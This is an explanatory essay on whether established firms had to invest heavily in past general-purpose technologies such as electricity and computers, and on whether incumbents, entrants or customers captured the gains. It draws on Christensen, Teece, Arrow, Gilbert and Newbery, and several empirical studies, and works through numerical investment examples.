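# Did established firms have to invest heavily in past general-purpose technologies, and who captured the growth?

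## What it means for a firm to need to invest

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving and makes further inventions easier. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. As each of them spread, some established firms grew, others shrank, and new firms appeared. Incumbents are firms that were already in their market when the technology arrived, and entrants are firms that came in with it or after it.

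People often conclude from these episodes that incumbents had to spend heavily on the new technology or decline, and that conclusion now matters for decisions about AI spending. It depends both on what happened to firms that invested and on what would have happened to the same firms if they had not, which is much harder to check. Without investing, incumbents might have held steady and only missed a chance to grow. Or the gains may have gone to customers and entrants whatever the incumbents did.

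### Defining and dating a general-purpose technology

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate its three criteria as pervasiveness, improvement and "innovation spawning". Such a technology spreads to most sectors, gets better with age so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent and produce new things. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, describes the last criterion as enabling complementary innovation in the sectors that apply the technology. For example, household electricity became worth its cost for most American families only after 1915, when small motors spread and inventors began to design appliances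 around them.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of these marks of a general-purpose technology to some degree. Of their two main cases, electricity spread more evenly across industries, while computers improved far faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960.

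Some economists have proposed longer lists of criteria for a general-purpose technology, and one criterion is that the technology has no substitutes. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that condition. They point out that everyone counts electricity as a general-purpose technology, yet gas and electricity companies were still competing for household customers in the 1930s. This matters for incumbents because a firm can still sell its old product if it remains a usable substitute.

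Whether a firm counts as an incumbent depends on when the technology arrived, and there are several possible dates for that. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and had a large power station running in New York by 1882. Mainframe computers were used to predict the winner of the 1952 US presidential election. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore start each era when the technology reaches one per cent diffusion in the median sector, the middle one when sectors are ranked by how much they use it. For electricity, they measured the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in 15 manufacturing sectors. Extrapolating between 1890 and 1900, they arrived at 1894, the year the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up. For computers, they measured the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors and arrived at 1971, the year of Intel's first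 microprocessor.

Under the same scheme, an era ends when the adoption curve flattens. For electricity, that happened in about 1929. The curve for computers had not flattened when the data ended in the early 2000s, so the computer era has a start date but no end date. The internet is not dated separately and counts as part of the computer era.

The one per cent threshold is a convention, and Jovanovic and Rousseau do not insist that it is right. One per cent of horsepower is also a different quantity from one per cent of the capital stock. A bigger difficulty in studying firms is that sectors moved at different speeds. Printers took up electricity well ahead of other manufacturers. By 1975 computers and software made up more than five per cent of the capital in six sectors, while some others did not adopt them substantially until after 1985. A firm founded in 1980 could therefore count as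 an entrant or an incumbent depending on its industry.

### Builders, adopters and makers of the old product

An incumbent can relate to the new technology in three ways. It may be a builder, which makes or supplies the technology, as a railway, a power company or a fibre network does. It may be an adopter, which uses the technology to make or sell something else, like a textile mill that installs electric motors or a bank that lets customers pay bills online. Or it may make the product that the technology is replacing, like a gaslight company in 1880 or a steam engine manufacturer in 1900.

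"Investing heavily" is an equally loose phrase. For a builder, it usually means capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and networks. The timing of that spending varies by technology. Cave and colleagues contrast railways and electricity grids, where builders must spend large sums before the technology yields anything, with computers, where spending can be spread over stages. They also note that cloud computing turned computing from a capital cost into a running cost for small firms. Some adopters can therefore use a technology extensively with almost no capital expenditure.

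For a firm adopting a new technology, needing to invest can mean buying the equipment and then reorganising the business around it. New England textile mills around 1900 often bought the equipment without reorganising. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and used it to turn the same shafts that had driven the looms before. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* formally models why the further investment takes time. In the model, each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or even falls until enough of those inputs exist. The slow gains from electrification are one of the paper's motivating cases. Jovanovic and Rousseau add a reason to expect incumbents to find this harder than entrants do. A new firm has no money sunk in the old technology and can arrange its work more flexibly, so the same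 motor may cost an old firm more to use well.

A firm can also buy another firm that already has the technology. Edward P. Allis & Company of Milwaukee was the largest maker of steam engines in the United States around 1900. It merged with three other machinery makers in 1901 to form Allis-Chalmers, and in 1904, according to the Encyclopedia of Milwaukee's *Allis-Chalmers Corporation*, the new company bought Bullock Electric, a Cincinnati manufacturer of electrical equipment. Allis had made generators before, so the purchase enlarged an existing line. Allis-Chalmers became a large employer and lasted until a bankruptcy in 1987. The purchase may not be why it survived, because the company also moved into gas engines and, later, tractors.

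The answer for one of these roles may not hold for another. Suppose the price of electricity falls by half. A power company earns less on each unit it sells, a mill that runs on electric motors has lower costs, and a gaslight company loses customers. Poor returns among power companies would not show that mills should have kept their steam engines. And if a mill waited ten years to electrify without harm, that would not show that a steam-engine maker could have waited too, because the mill still had cloth to sell while the engine maker was losing its whole market.

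Firms also change roles, which complicates any count of winners and losers. Six New York gaslight companies merged in November 1884, two years after Edison's power station opened in lower Manhattan. As makers of the threatened product, they responded by promoting gas for heating and cooking. Over the following decades the merged company also bought electric companies, including Edison's, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Con Edison American Utility Company*. By 1932 it was the largest supplier of electricity in the world, and in 1936 it took the name Consolidated Edison. In a study that sorted firms by their business in 1884, it would be classified as an incumbent that survived the loss of its main product, but if the study used 1932 instead, it would be classified as a successful builder.

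### Need, opportunity and the do-nothing baseline

Whether a firm needed to invest depends on what it would have earned without the investment, which is its do-nothing baseline. Finance courses teach a version of this idea. BYU-Idaho's textbook chapter *Capital Budgeting* tells managers to ask whether each expected cash flow would exist without the project. Governments use the idea too. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to compare every proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue.

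The Treasury guide adds that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", because people go on pursuing their aims by other means. Firms do too, so a firm's "do-nothing baseline" should include its other activities. A gas company that stayed out of electricity in the 1890s could still develop its gas business. National Grid's history of the British gas industry describes how the gas mantle, a fitting invented by Carl Auer von Welsbach, let gas match electric light from the 1890s, while the companies expanded into hot water and heating. The baseline for a gas company deciding whether to build power stations should therefore include sales from gas lighting, hot water and heating. It should also include the actions of rivals, who may adopt the technology whatever the firm decides.

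An investment is an opportunity if the firm would hold steady without it and grow with it. It is a need if the firm would decline without it. In both cases, the investment must also be worth its cost.

Take two firms, each worth 100 today and each able to invest 20.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | 100 | 100 |
| Value if it invests, before the cost | 130 | 90 |
| Value if it invests, after the cost of 20 | 110 | 70 |
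| Value if it does not invest | 100 | 60 |
| Net gain from investing | 10 | 10 |

Both firms should invest, because each ends up 10 better off than it would have been otherwise. The investment is an opportunity for A and a need for B. An observer who later sees that both spent the same amount, and that A grew while B shrank, would naturally but wrongly conclude that the investment worked for A and failed for B. Correcting this mistake requires knowing each firm's value without the investment, which nobody observes once the firm has invested.

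A firm should invest when its value with the investment, less the cost, exceeds its value without it. Because this rule doesn't include the firm's value today, the size of the net gain can't show whether the investment is a need or an opportunity. If B's managers wrongly assume that the firm will stay at its current value of 100 without the investment, they will compare 70 with 100 and turn down an investment worth making. The textbook chapter comes close to encouraging this mistake when it excludes any cash that was already flowing before the project. For B, the whole benefit of investing is cash that already flows and would otherwise stop.

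The opposite mistake is to exaggerate the decline. If someone persuades A's managers that the firm will fall to 60 without the investment, they will be willing to pay up to 70 for it instead of 30. The Treasury guide warns officials that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes acting look better than it is.

A firm's decline does not by itself show that it needs to invest, either. Suppose a firm will be worth 60 if it does nothing and 75 if it invests, before subtracting the same cost of 20. Investing would leave it worth 55, which is less than if it did nothing, even though the new technology is hurting its business.

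Research on business computing draws a similar distinction between "strategic advantage" and "strategic necessity". In *Strategic Information Technology Investments*, Clemons and Weber (1990) argued from experience, not a statistical test, that a computer system may be crucial to a firm even when it gives no edge over rivals, and that ordinary financial analysis works poorly for both kinds of investment. In *Firm Strategy and the Internet in U.S. Commercial Banking*, Goh and Kauffman (2013) tested the distinction with data on federally insured American banks from 2003 to 2005. They found both motives behind the banks' spending on internet banking, and found that the spending improved performance. Banks that were already performing well were more likely to invest. The study adjusted for this, since simply comparing banks that invested with those that did not would have overstated the benefit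 of internet banking.

A baseline is especially hard to establish for general-purpose technologies because, as Cave and colleagues observe, their effects reach so widely that a suitable one is often missing. Managers at the time were no better placed than historians to identify one. Bresnahan argues that inventors often cannot know what others will do with a new technology, because later uses depend on inventions and markets that do not exist yet. An incumbent trying to guess its future without the technology had the same problem, so an investment that looks necessary in hindsight may have been a gamble when the firm made it.

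### What counts as capturing the growth

Value capture is the share of a technology's total benefit that a given group keeps, whether as profit, market value or lower prices. A group can gain by one measure and lose by another. Profit is the most direct measure for a firm, but it may arrive many years after the spending. Market value, the price investors put on a firm, includes their guesses about those later profits and moves when the guesses change. Share of sales shows who serves the customers, but an incumbent can hold its share while competition removes the profit. The benefit to customers is largely missing from company accounts. When computers became 10,000 times cheaper, most of the gain to buyers was never any firm's revenue.

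"Incumbents captured the growth" could mean that established firms kept most of the sales, that their shareholders became richer, or that the firms kept more of the benefit than their customers did. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

There are three competing views of this history. The first view is that incumbents must invest or decline, as in Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* summarises the theory as a story of firms that improve their products beyond what customers need and then founder, even though they could have responded. The second view is that incumbents can often wait, buy the technology later, or rely on complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as distribution, brands, customers and factories. The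 third view is that the builders of a technology rarely keep the gains from it, because competition passes most of those gains on to adopters and customers.

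## The view that established firms must invest or decline

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave this view its best-known phrase, "creative destruction", in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942). He thought competition from new products and production methods mattered far more than price competition between firms with the same product and technology, which was the focus of the prevailing theory of his day. A price war costs a firm part of its margin, but a new product or production method can take away its whole market. He wrote that such competition strikes at existing firms' "foundations and their very lives" (quoted in Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*).

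Schumpeter called innovation an "ever-present threat", so a firm can be in danger before any rival appears. If so, this year's profits are a poor guide to what the firm would earn if it did nothing. But Schumpeter was describing how an economy changes, not advising firms. We can't tell from his argument how fast incumbents should expect to lose ground. Only evidence such as the share prices of old firms can show that. The innovator also need not be a new firm. Schumpeter preferred some degree of monopoly to perfect competition, and an incumbent can be the one that makes the old product obsolete.

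### How disk-drive makers lost their markets

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, wanted to know why incumbents so often fail to do this. Leading firms in computers, retailing and steel had lost their positions even though analysts and the business press admired their management. He looked for the reason in the history of hard disk drives, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018, *Disruptive Innovation*).

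Over those years the standard drive shrank from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, then 3.5. Makers of 14-inch drives sold them to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted more storage at a lower cost per megabyte. The first 8-inch drives held less and cost more per megabyte, so mainframe manufacturers did not want them. Minicomputer makers did, because their machines were smaller, and new firms grew by supplying them. The 8-inch drives improved until they were good enough for mainframes too, and the new firms then took the older firms' customers. Much the same happened when desktop computer makers began buying 5.25-inch drives, and again when 3.5-inch drives went into portable computers.

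Christensen distinguished sustaining innovations from disruptive ones. Incumbents usually led sustaining innovations, which improve a product in ways that its main customers already value, such as capacity. Entrants usually led disruptive innovations, which are worse by those standards at first but appeal to customers at the edge of the market for other reasons, such as small size or a low price.

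This was at first only a correlation, and the explanation came later, in several steps. Middle managers decide which proposals to pass up, and they favour projects that promise high margins from large markets with known customers. A disruptive product promises low margins from a small market, so it loses out, sometimes even when senior managers want it. The firm also depends on its existing customers for revenue, and they have no use for the new product. Meanwhile the entrant improves its product and has good reason to move up to customers who pay more. The incumbent has little reason to fight for its least profitable customers, so it retreats towards its most profitable ones. Each decision is sensible when the firm makes it, but the firm eventually runs out of more profitable customers to retreat to.

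The leading disk-drive makers invested heavily in better versions of the drives they already sold, while the early small drives mostly combined components that anyone could buy. Christensen's history therefore supports the claim that an established firm can decline because it didn't make a particular investment, but gives much less support to the claim that the investment has to be large.

The theory also holds that the same technology can be disruptive for some firms and not for others. Christensen and colleagues give the internet as an example. It was a sustaining innovation for mail-order retailers, who could use it to earn more from their existing business model, but it was disruptive for retailers whose costs were in their shops. A general-purpose technology reaches most sectors, so it will usually be both sustaining and disruptive.

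### What an incumbent gains by innovating first

Economists approached the same problem through incentives, without assuming that managers make mistakes. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm with no existing profits to lose. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist may have more to gain. Both arguments are correct under their own assumptions, as an example can show.

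In a simple example, nobody would buy a product at $100, but each dollar off that price sells one more unit. Each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80, which sells 20 units and earns $400. An invention then cuts the unit cost to $40. The monopolist's best price becomes $70, and it sells 30 units and earns $900. The invention is worth $500 to the monopolist, because it was already earning $400.

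Arrow compared this with an inventor who licenses the same invention to a competitive industry. Competition has already pushed the price down to the old cost of $60, at which customers buy 40 units. The inventor can charge producers up to $20 a unit for the licence, or $800 in total. If the research is expected to cost $600, it is therefore worthwhile for the inventor but not for the monopolist. The monopolist gains less because its new profit partly replaces its old profit. Business writers call this loss cannibalisation when a firm's new product takes sales from its old one.

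In Arrow's comparison, only the monopolist can invent for its own market. Gilbert and Newbery assumed instead that an entrant could patent the invention if the monopolist did not. The entrant would charge just under $60, a price the monopolist could not match without losing money on every unit.

| | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | $400 | $0 |
| The incumbent gets the patent | $900 | $0 |
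| The entrant gets the patent | $0 | $800 |

The patent is now worth $900 to the incumbent, which would otherwise earn nothing, and $800 to the entrant, so the incumbent can outbid the entrant. Investing early to keep rivals from taking a market is called pre-emption. It is profitable whenever a monopolist with the invention would earn more than the incumbent and the entrant would earn together as competitors. This is usually true, because competition passes some of the profit to customers.

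Arrow therefore disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery about what the incumbent earns if it does nothing. In Arrow's case it keeps its $400, so the invention is an opportunity, while in Gilbert and Newbery's it keeps nothing, so the invention is a need. If the bidding reaches $800, the incumbent wins the patent and is left with $100, a quarter of what it earned before, but it was still right to bid because it would otherwise have earned nothing.

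According to the *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Gilbert and Newbery's thesis is that the patent system encourages a monopolist that is inefficient at research to pre-empt more efficient rivals by outspending them. In the example, the monopolist could spend an eighth more than the entrant on the same invention and still come out ahead. An unused patent also keeps the entrant out, so an incumbent can spend to pre-empt a rival without adopting the technology.

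The incumbent's advantage shrinks as inventions become more important. If the invention cut the cost to $10 instead of $40, the old technology would no longer limit the price, and whoever held the patent would charge $55 and earn $2,025. The incumbent and the entrant would then bid the same amount.

Pre-emption also depends on research being predictable. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, effort is certain to lead to discovery, and a tiny lead is enough to deter rivals. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts this with models in which past research does not affect a firm's present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead and pre-empt the others. The incumbent also keeps earning its old profit until someone makes the discovery, so it has less reason to hurry than an entrant. Early work on a general-purpose technology is probably closer to these models than to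 Gilbert and Newbery's.

The incentive to develop new products also differs from the incentive to find cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that a firm selling both the old and the new product can have a stronger incentive to innovate than an entrant that would compete with the old product. In its model, this happens only if the new product is better. Christensen's disruptive products start out worse, so the result fits his account of why incumbents neglected them, without assuming that management failed.

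Theory alone cannot show whether the fear of cannibalisation or the motive to pre-empt is stronger, though Mitsuru Igami has estimated both for disk-drive makers. Some evidence suggests that leading firms continue to invest. Kiedaisch, who uses Gilbert and Newbery's mechanism in a growth model where incumbents do all the research, cites figures showing that the 200 American firms that spent most on research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the research spending of the top 200 in 2003. This is consistent with pre-emption, but it does not show what would have happened to these firms if they had spent less.

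### The profits a firm assumes it will keep

Managers can also underinvest because they get the baseline wrong. Christensen, Kaufman and Shih (2008), in *Innovation Killers*, blame the way firms use discounted cash flow analysis. This method calculates today's value of a sum due in *n* years by dividing it by (1 + *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the annual return the firm could earn elsewhere. At 8 per cent, 100 due in ten years is worth about 46 now.

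The three accept the mathematics but object to analysts' assumption that the firm's present profits will continue without the investment. Competitors will usually keep investing, which pushes down the prices, margins and sales of a firm that does not. Firm B's managers would turn down a good project if they made this mistake. The three call it Parmenides' fallacy, Philip Bobbitt's term, after the Greek philosopher who argued that nothing changes.

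Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and will keep earning that for ten years if it spends 200 now. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, with each year's profit arriving at the end of the year, those profits are worth 671 today.

| Yearly profit without the investment | Value today of ten years' profit | Net gain from spending 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 671 | −200 |
| Falls 5 per cent a year | 528 | −57 |
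| Falls 10 per cent a year | 419 | +52 |

If profits would have stayed level without the investment, the firm has spent 200 and gained nothing. If they would have fallen by 10 per cent a year, to 90 in the first year and about 35 in the tenth, the investment saves profits worth 252 and is worth making. If they would have fallen by 5 per cent a year, it saves only 143, and the firm should not make it, even though its business is shrinking. The investment breaks even if profits would have fallen by about 7.5 per cent a year.

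The answer therefore depends on the assumed rate of decline, which is the number managers know least about. Christensen, Kaufman and Shih say that forecasting it is even harder than forecasting the returns from an innovation. They recommend comparing the investment with a range of scenarios and believe that the most realistic is often a deteriorating one. They cite Eileen Rudden of the Boston Consulting Group, who argued that firms that do nothing usually face a nonlinear decline. This is a good reason to reject the level baseline as a default, but it doesn't help a particular firm choose between a rate of 5 per cent and 10, and someone who wants the project approved can choose the higher rate.

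The example also assumes that the investment stops the decline completely. If spending 200 only slows the decline from 10 per cent a year to 5, it saves profits worth 109, and the firm loses 91 by investing, even though it faced a steep decline.

The result also depends on when the decline begins. Analysts commonly forecast cash for three to five years and use a single figure, the terminal value, for everything after that. They divide the last forecast year's cash by *r* − *g*, where *g* is the growth rate they expect from then on, and discount the result to today. Christensen and colleagues say that terminal values often make up more than half of a project's estimated value, while the decline of a firm that does nothing often speeds up only in the fifth year or later. The calculation is therefore crudest for the years that matter most. If profits in the example held level for five years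 and then fell by 10 per cent a year, the investment would lose 132 over the ten years. Counting later years could turn that into a gain, provided the investment kept working. But a firm with five safe years might also be able to spend the 200 later.

Their article makes a related criticism of how firms treat money they have already spent. An incumbent with a working factory often finds it cheaper to get more output from it than to build a new one, while an entrant has no old factory and builds with the new technology. The incumbent may end up with an obsolete plant even if it makes the right choice each time.

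### When rivals' spending makes spending necessary

The decline assumed in the cash-flow example may in practice come from rivals making the same calculation. For example, suppose two firms each earn 100 and share a market equally, and either can spend 30 on a computerised ordering system. If only one firm has the system, it draws enough customers from the other to take 50 of its profit. If both have it, no customers switch.

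| | B spends | B does not spend |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends** | A earns 70, B earns 70 | A earns 120, B earns 50 |
| **A does not spend** | A earns 50, B earns 120 | A earns 100, B earns 100 |

A earns more by spending, whatever B does. It earns 70 instead of 50 if B spends, and 120 instead of 100 if B does not. B is in the same position, so both firms spend and each earns 70. Each would earn 100 if neither spent, but neither firm can bring that about alone. An agreement not to invest would probably break competition law, and an entrant would have no reason to honour it.

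A can gain from the system if B doesn't invest in one, but needs it if B does. Clemons and Weber call the second case a "strategic necessity". Both firms become less profitable, but each would have lost another 20 by not investing. Their customers get a better way to order.

A race like this starts only if the technology moves enough business between firms. If the system shifted 20 of profit instead of 50, it would not be worth paying 30 for, whatever the other firm did. Managers who say they have to invest because competitors are investing are assuming that enough customers would otherwise leave, and the competitors' spending alone does not establish that.

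### Testing the view on Christensen's own cases

In a 2015 article for MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory of disruptive innovation more widely, using the 77 examples of disruption that Christensen and Michael Raynor had given in two books. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each example and did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They asked about four elements of the theory: whether incumbents had been steadily improving their products, whether the products had become better than customers needed, whether incumbents could have responded to the newcomer, and whether the incumbents floundered.

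The experts found all four elements in only seven cases. They most often rejected the idea that products had exceeded customers' needs, doing so in 60 cases. In 24 cases, they doubted that incumbents had been improving much. For instance, local butchers in the 1880s were using methods that had not changed for decades when the meatpackers Swift and Armour began shipping beef by refrigerated railcar.

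These results weaken Christensen's explanation more than the claim that incumbents must invest or decline. A firm may need to invest whether or not its product is better than customers require. The other two counts are more relevant to that claim. Incumbents floundered in about 62 per cent of the cases and survived or coexisted with the newcomer in the other 38 per cent. Christensen and Raynor picked the cases to illustrate disruption, so the share of all incumbents that flounder when facing a new technology is probably lower. All the figures are also experts' judgements, and another panel might classify some cases differently.

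The experts also thought incumbents had been unable to respond in 30 of the cases. Christensen and Raynor had suggested that national postal services could have offered email. One expert replied that postal executives had little control even over their own prices and labour practices, and the services also lacked the skills to compete with an internet company such as AOL. Sawmills were also poorly placed to become plastics manufacturers. No investment that firms like these could have made would have prevented their decline, so their decline is not evidence that investing would have saved them.

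King and Baatartogtokh found other explanations for many of the failures. Bethlehem Steel had promised its workers pensions and health care while trade barriers protected it, and could not pay for them once the barriers fell. In at least 40 per cent of the cases, changing conditions favoured larger operations, so the market had room for fewer firms of any age. The bookseller Borders had high fixed costs and needed nearly all of its customers, so it got into trouble when Amazon took some of them.

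In at least 30 per cent of the cases, entrants had an advantage because they far outnumbered incumbents. When new motorways or the internet opened up many possible businesses at once, incumbents tried new ideas as readily as entrants did. If 10 incumbents and 190 entrants each have the same chance of finding the best business model, an entrant will find it 95 per cent of the time. A history that covered only the winners would make the incumbents look slow, even though they did as well, on average, as the entrants.

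The disk-drive industry is an unusual place to look for a general rule. Christensen wrote that no other industry in history had changed so pervasively, rapidly and relentlessly. A drive maker could lose its lead within a few years, whereas American factories took more than three decades to electrify. The line between old and new firms was also less clear than the theory suggests, because people who had left the incumbents founded many of the entrants. Even in this industry, the leaders often recovered. Seagate overlooked the 3.5-inch drive but lost its lead only temporarily, and an expert who had studied the industry told King and Baatartogtokh that established drive makers usually responded well. Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower also predicted that firms that stuck with 2.5-inch drives would lose to makers of 1.8-inch drives, but by 2015 the 2.5-inch drive was one of the industry's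 two main formats and nobody made the 1.8-inch drive any more.

Christensen's defenders answer that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts, and the 2018 article by Christensen and colleagues collects several tests. In 2004 Christensen and his co-authors forecast whether new technologies would displace the leaders in six industries, and they were right about four. Raynor later used the theory to predict which of 48 ventures started by the chip maker Intel would survive, without knowing the outcomes. He predicted success for ventures that were either sustaining innovations in markets where Intel was already established or disruptive innovations with their own autonomous units. His predictions were better than chance by a statistically significant margin. Business students also became better at picking the survivors after a basic lesson in the theory.

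Six industries are too few to show much. The Intel result is stronger, although by the paper's own account the sample was small and survival is a coarse measure of success. But it concerns which new ventures survive inside a large company. To support the claim that incumbents must invest, it would have to show that Intel would have declined without those ventures.

The same article makes the claim more precise by citing Clark Gilbert's study of how newspapers responded to digital media. Newspapers whose executives saw it as a threat invested more in it than those whose executives saw it as an opportunity. The money was often not enough, because the newspapers kept working in their old ways. One paper in the study kept its market lead through the change, and unlike its competitors, it had set up its digital business as a separate venture from the start. How these newspapers organised their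 investment seems to have mattered at least as much as how much they invested.

Some firms that could respond may have been right not to. An established airline would have needed different aircraft, new workers, new airports and new gates to copy the low-cost airlines. One of King and Baatartogtokh's experts thought it better to adapt without changing the whole business. Another thought Sony, which lost money on digital displays, should have prepared to leave that market instead of defending its position. The director of a research programme on corporate strategy told King and Baatartogtokh that managers of firms with the right capabilities tend to adopt the new technology, while those at weaker firms take what profit they can from the old business while it lasts.

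## The view that established firms can wait, buy in or use other strengths

Christensen's disk-drive makers sold to computer manufacturers, who could compare two drives and buy the one that suited them. But many customers also want someone to deliver the product, repair it and train their staff, which a new firm with a better product may be unable to do. An incumbent that already provides these services can let others pay for the early experiments. It can later copy the product, buy the company that makes it, or sell it on that company's behalf. If this works, heavy early investment is often optional and sometimes a mistake.

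### How an inventor loses the profit

The main theory behind this view comes from the economist David Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article. He asked why the firm that invents a product can earn less from it than "a fast second or even a slow third" (quoted in *Appropriability and Firm Strategy*).

His main example is the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI, a British company that made records and electronics, developed it and launched it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service, developed competing scanners. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare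 had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. General Electric later bought what was left of that business.

Teece's explanation of such outcomes starts with how easily others can copy the invention. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can design around many other patents at modest cost. If copying is hard, the inventor has time to correct the design and to build or buy whatever else it needs. Teece considers copying easy in most cases, and then the inventor has to get the design right quickly and reach customers before imitators do.

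Being first does little to help a firm choose the right design. Several designs compete early in a product's life, and a firm that commits to one may choose badly. De Havilland's Comet, a British jet airliner, entered service in 1952, about six years before Boeing's 707. The Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had committed so much to producing it that it could not switch to a design like Boeing's. Once one design becomes standard, firms compete more on price, and factories and distribution start to matter more than ideas.

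At that point the inventor needs complementary assets. Some are generic and can be bought or hired by anyone, such as the ordinary machinery that makes running shoes. Others are specialised and take years to build, such as a sales force that hospitals trust. An inventor that needs specialised assets has to deal with the firms that own them, which are often incumbents.

An incumbent can profit from someone else's invention if its own asset is harder to replace than the invention is. Suppose a new product will earn 100 a year, but only a firm with a trained sales force can sell it. If five companies can make the product and a sixth has the only sales force, the sixth can make the five bid against each other and keep nearly all of the 100. If one company has a secure patent and five others have sales forces, the patent holder keeps nearly all of it. If there is one of each, they have to bargain,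 because neither earns anything without the other. If there are five of each, competition lowers the price and most of the 100 goes to customers.

General Electric avoided the cost of being first, but it still had to pay for research to build its own scanner. EMI was also unlucky. In 1977 the US government began requiring approval for purchases of expensive medical equipment, which severely cut the market just as EMI's competitors arrived.

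Teece's other main example, IBM's personal computer of 1981, looks weaker in hindsight. The computer contained no advanced technology, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 of them by the end of 1984, and Teece thought it might have overtaken Apple for good. Two decades later, Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, counted IBM among the incumbents that had lost ground to Compaq, Intel and Microsoft. IBM had used Microsoft's operating system to get its computer to market quickly. IBM's existing strengths put it ahead in the first years of the new market but did not protect it for long after that.

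### Industries where complementary assets protected incumbents

Rothaermel and Hill tested the theory using 26 years of data from four industries in which a new technology made much of the incumbents' technical knowledge obsolete. They predicted that incumbents would do worse where newcomers needed only generic assets, and better where newcomers needed specialised assets that the incumbents owned.

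| Industry | New technology | What newcomers needed to sell it | Alliances per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Shops and independent resellers | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Independent resellers | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Expertise in drug trials and regulation, large sales forces | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Mobile telephony | The incumbents' switching networks | 53 |

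The results broadly supported both predictions. The number of alliances also fits the theory, because newcomers should want to work only with incumbents that own something they need. For example, the biotechnology company Genentech developed a genetically engineered human insulin, and the established drug company Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it from 1982. Few young companies could afford to bring a new drug to market themselves, which could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years.

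In steel, by contrast, new companies such as Nucor melted scrap in electric furnaces and sold the steel through resellers who already served the whole industry. Their share of steel sales in the United States grew from nothing to half in the 30 years to 2000, and many of the older steelmakers went bankrupt. But the new mills needed only about a tenth as much capital per ton of capacity as the older ones, so the older firms' problem was not that the new technology required an enormous investment.

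Rothaermel and Hill studied only four industries, and they classified the assets when they already knew roughly what had happened in each one. Drug companies may also have done well after biotechnology arrived for unrelated reasons. According to Birkinshaw's *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (2023), Pfizer grew in this period mainly by marketing conventional drugs such as Lipitor and Viagra. Pfizer is therefore a poor example of a firm profiting from biotechnology, though it does show how long an old technology can stay profitable.

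Mary Tripsas's 1997 history of typesetting machines covers three changes of technology between 1886 and 1990, starting with machines that cast type from hot metal. According to Rothaermel and Hill, her study showed that specialised complementary assets can shield established firms from such changes. One of these assets was a library of typefaces. Printers wanted to keep using particular typefaces, and established makers such as Mergenthaler Linotype owned many of them. A newcomer could build a better machine and still lack the typefaces its customers wanted. The established makers still had to develop new machines, but they had more time to do it.

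### How often newcomers displaced the market leader

Case studies like these can't show how common either outcome is. In 2000, Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis looked for a general pattern in a historical sample of radical innovations in consumer durables and office products. Small firms and newcomers were more likely to introduce such innovations before the Second World War, but large firms and incumbents were more likely to do so after it. This is good evidence that incumbents can innovate, but weaker evidence that they can wait, because a firm that introduces a radical innovation has usually invested in it.

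Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, studied who displaced whom in seven markets, including lighting, computer printers, music recording and painkillers. They tracked all 36 basic technologies ever sold in those markets, for an average of about 50 years. Choosing markets first and then including every technology avoids the main weakness of Christensen's hand-picked examples.

They counted a "firm disruption" when a firm using a new technology gained a larger market share than the leading firm in the old one. If the old leader became the largest seller of the new technology, there was no disruption. Only 22 per cent of the technologies led to a firm disruption. Incumbents caused 62 per cent of these disruptions. Entrants whose technology had started out worse than the established one, as in Christensen's theory, caused 25 per cent.

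The percentages come from only about eight cases (22 per cent of 36). Entrants with an initially inferior technology displaced the leader in about two of them, and other incumbents did so in about five. The study counts any firm already in the market as an incumbent, however small its share, so the 62 per cent includes leaders that lost their position to a smaller established rival. Sood and Tellis warn that many incumbents lost their dominance and later failed.

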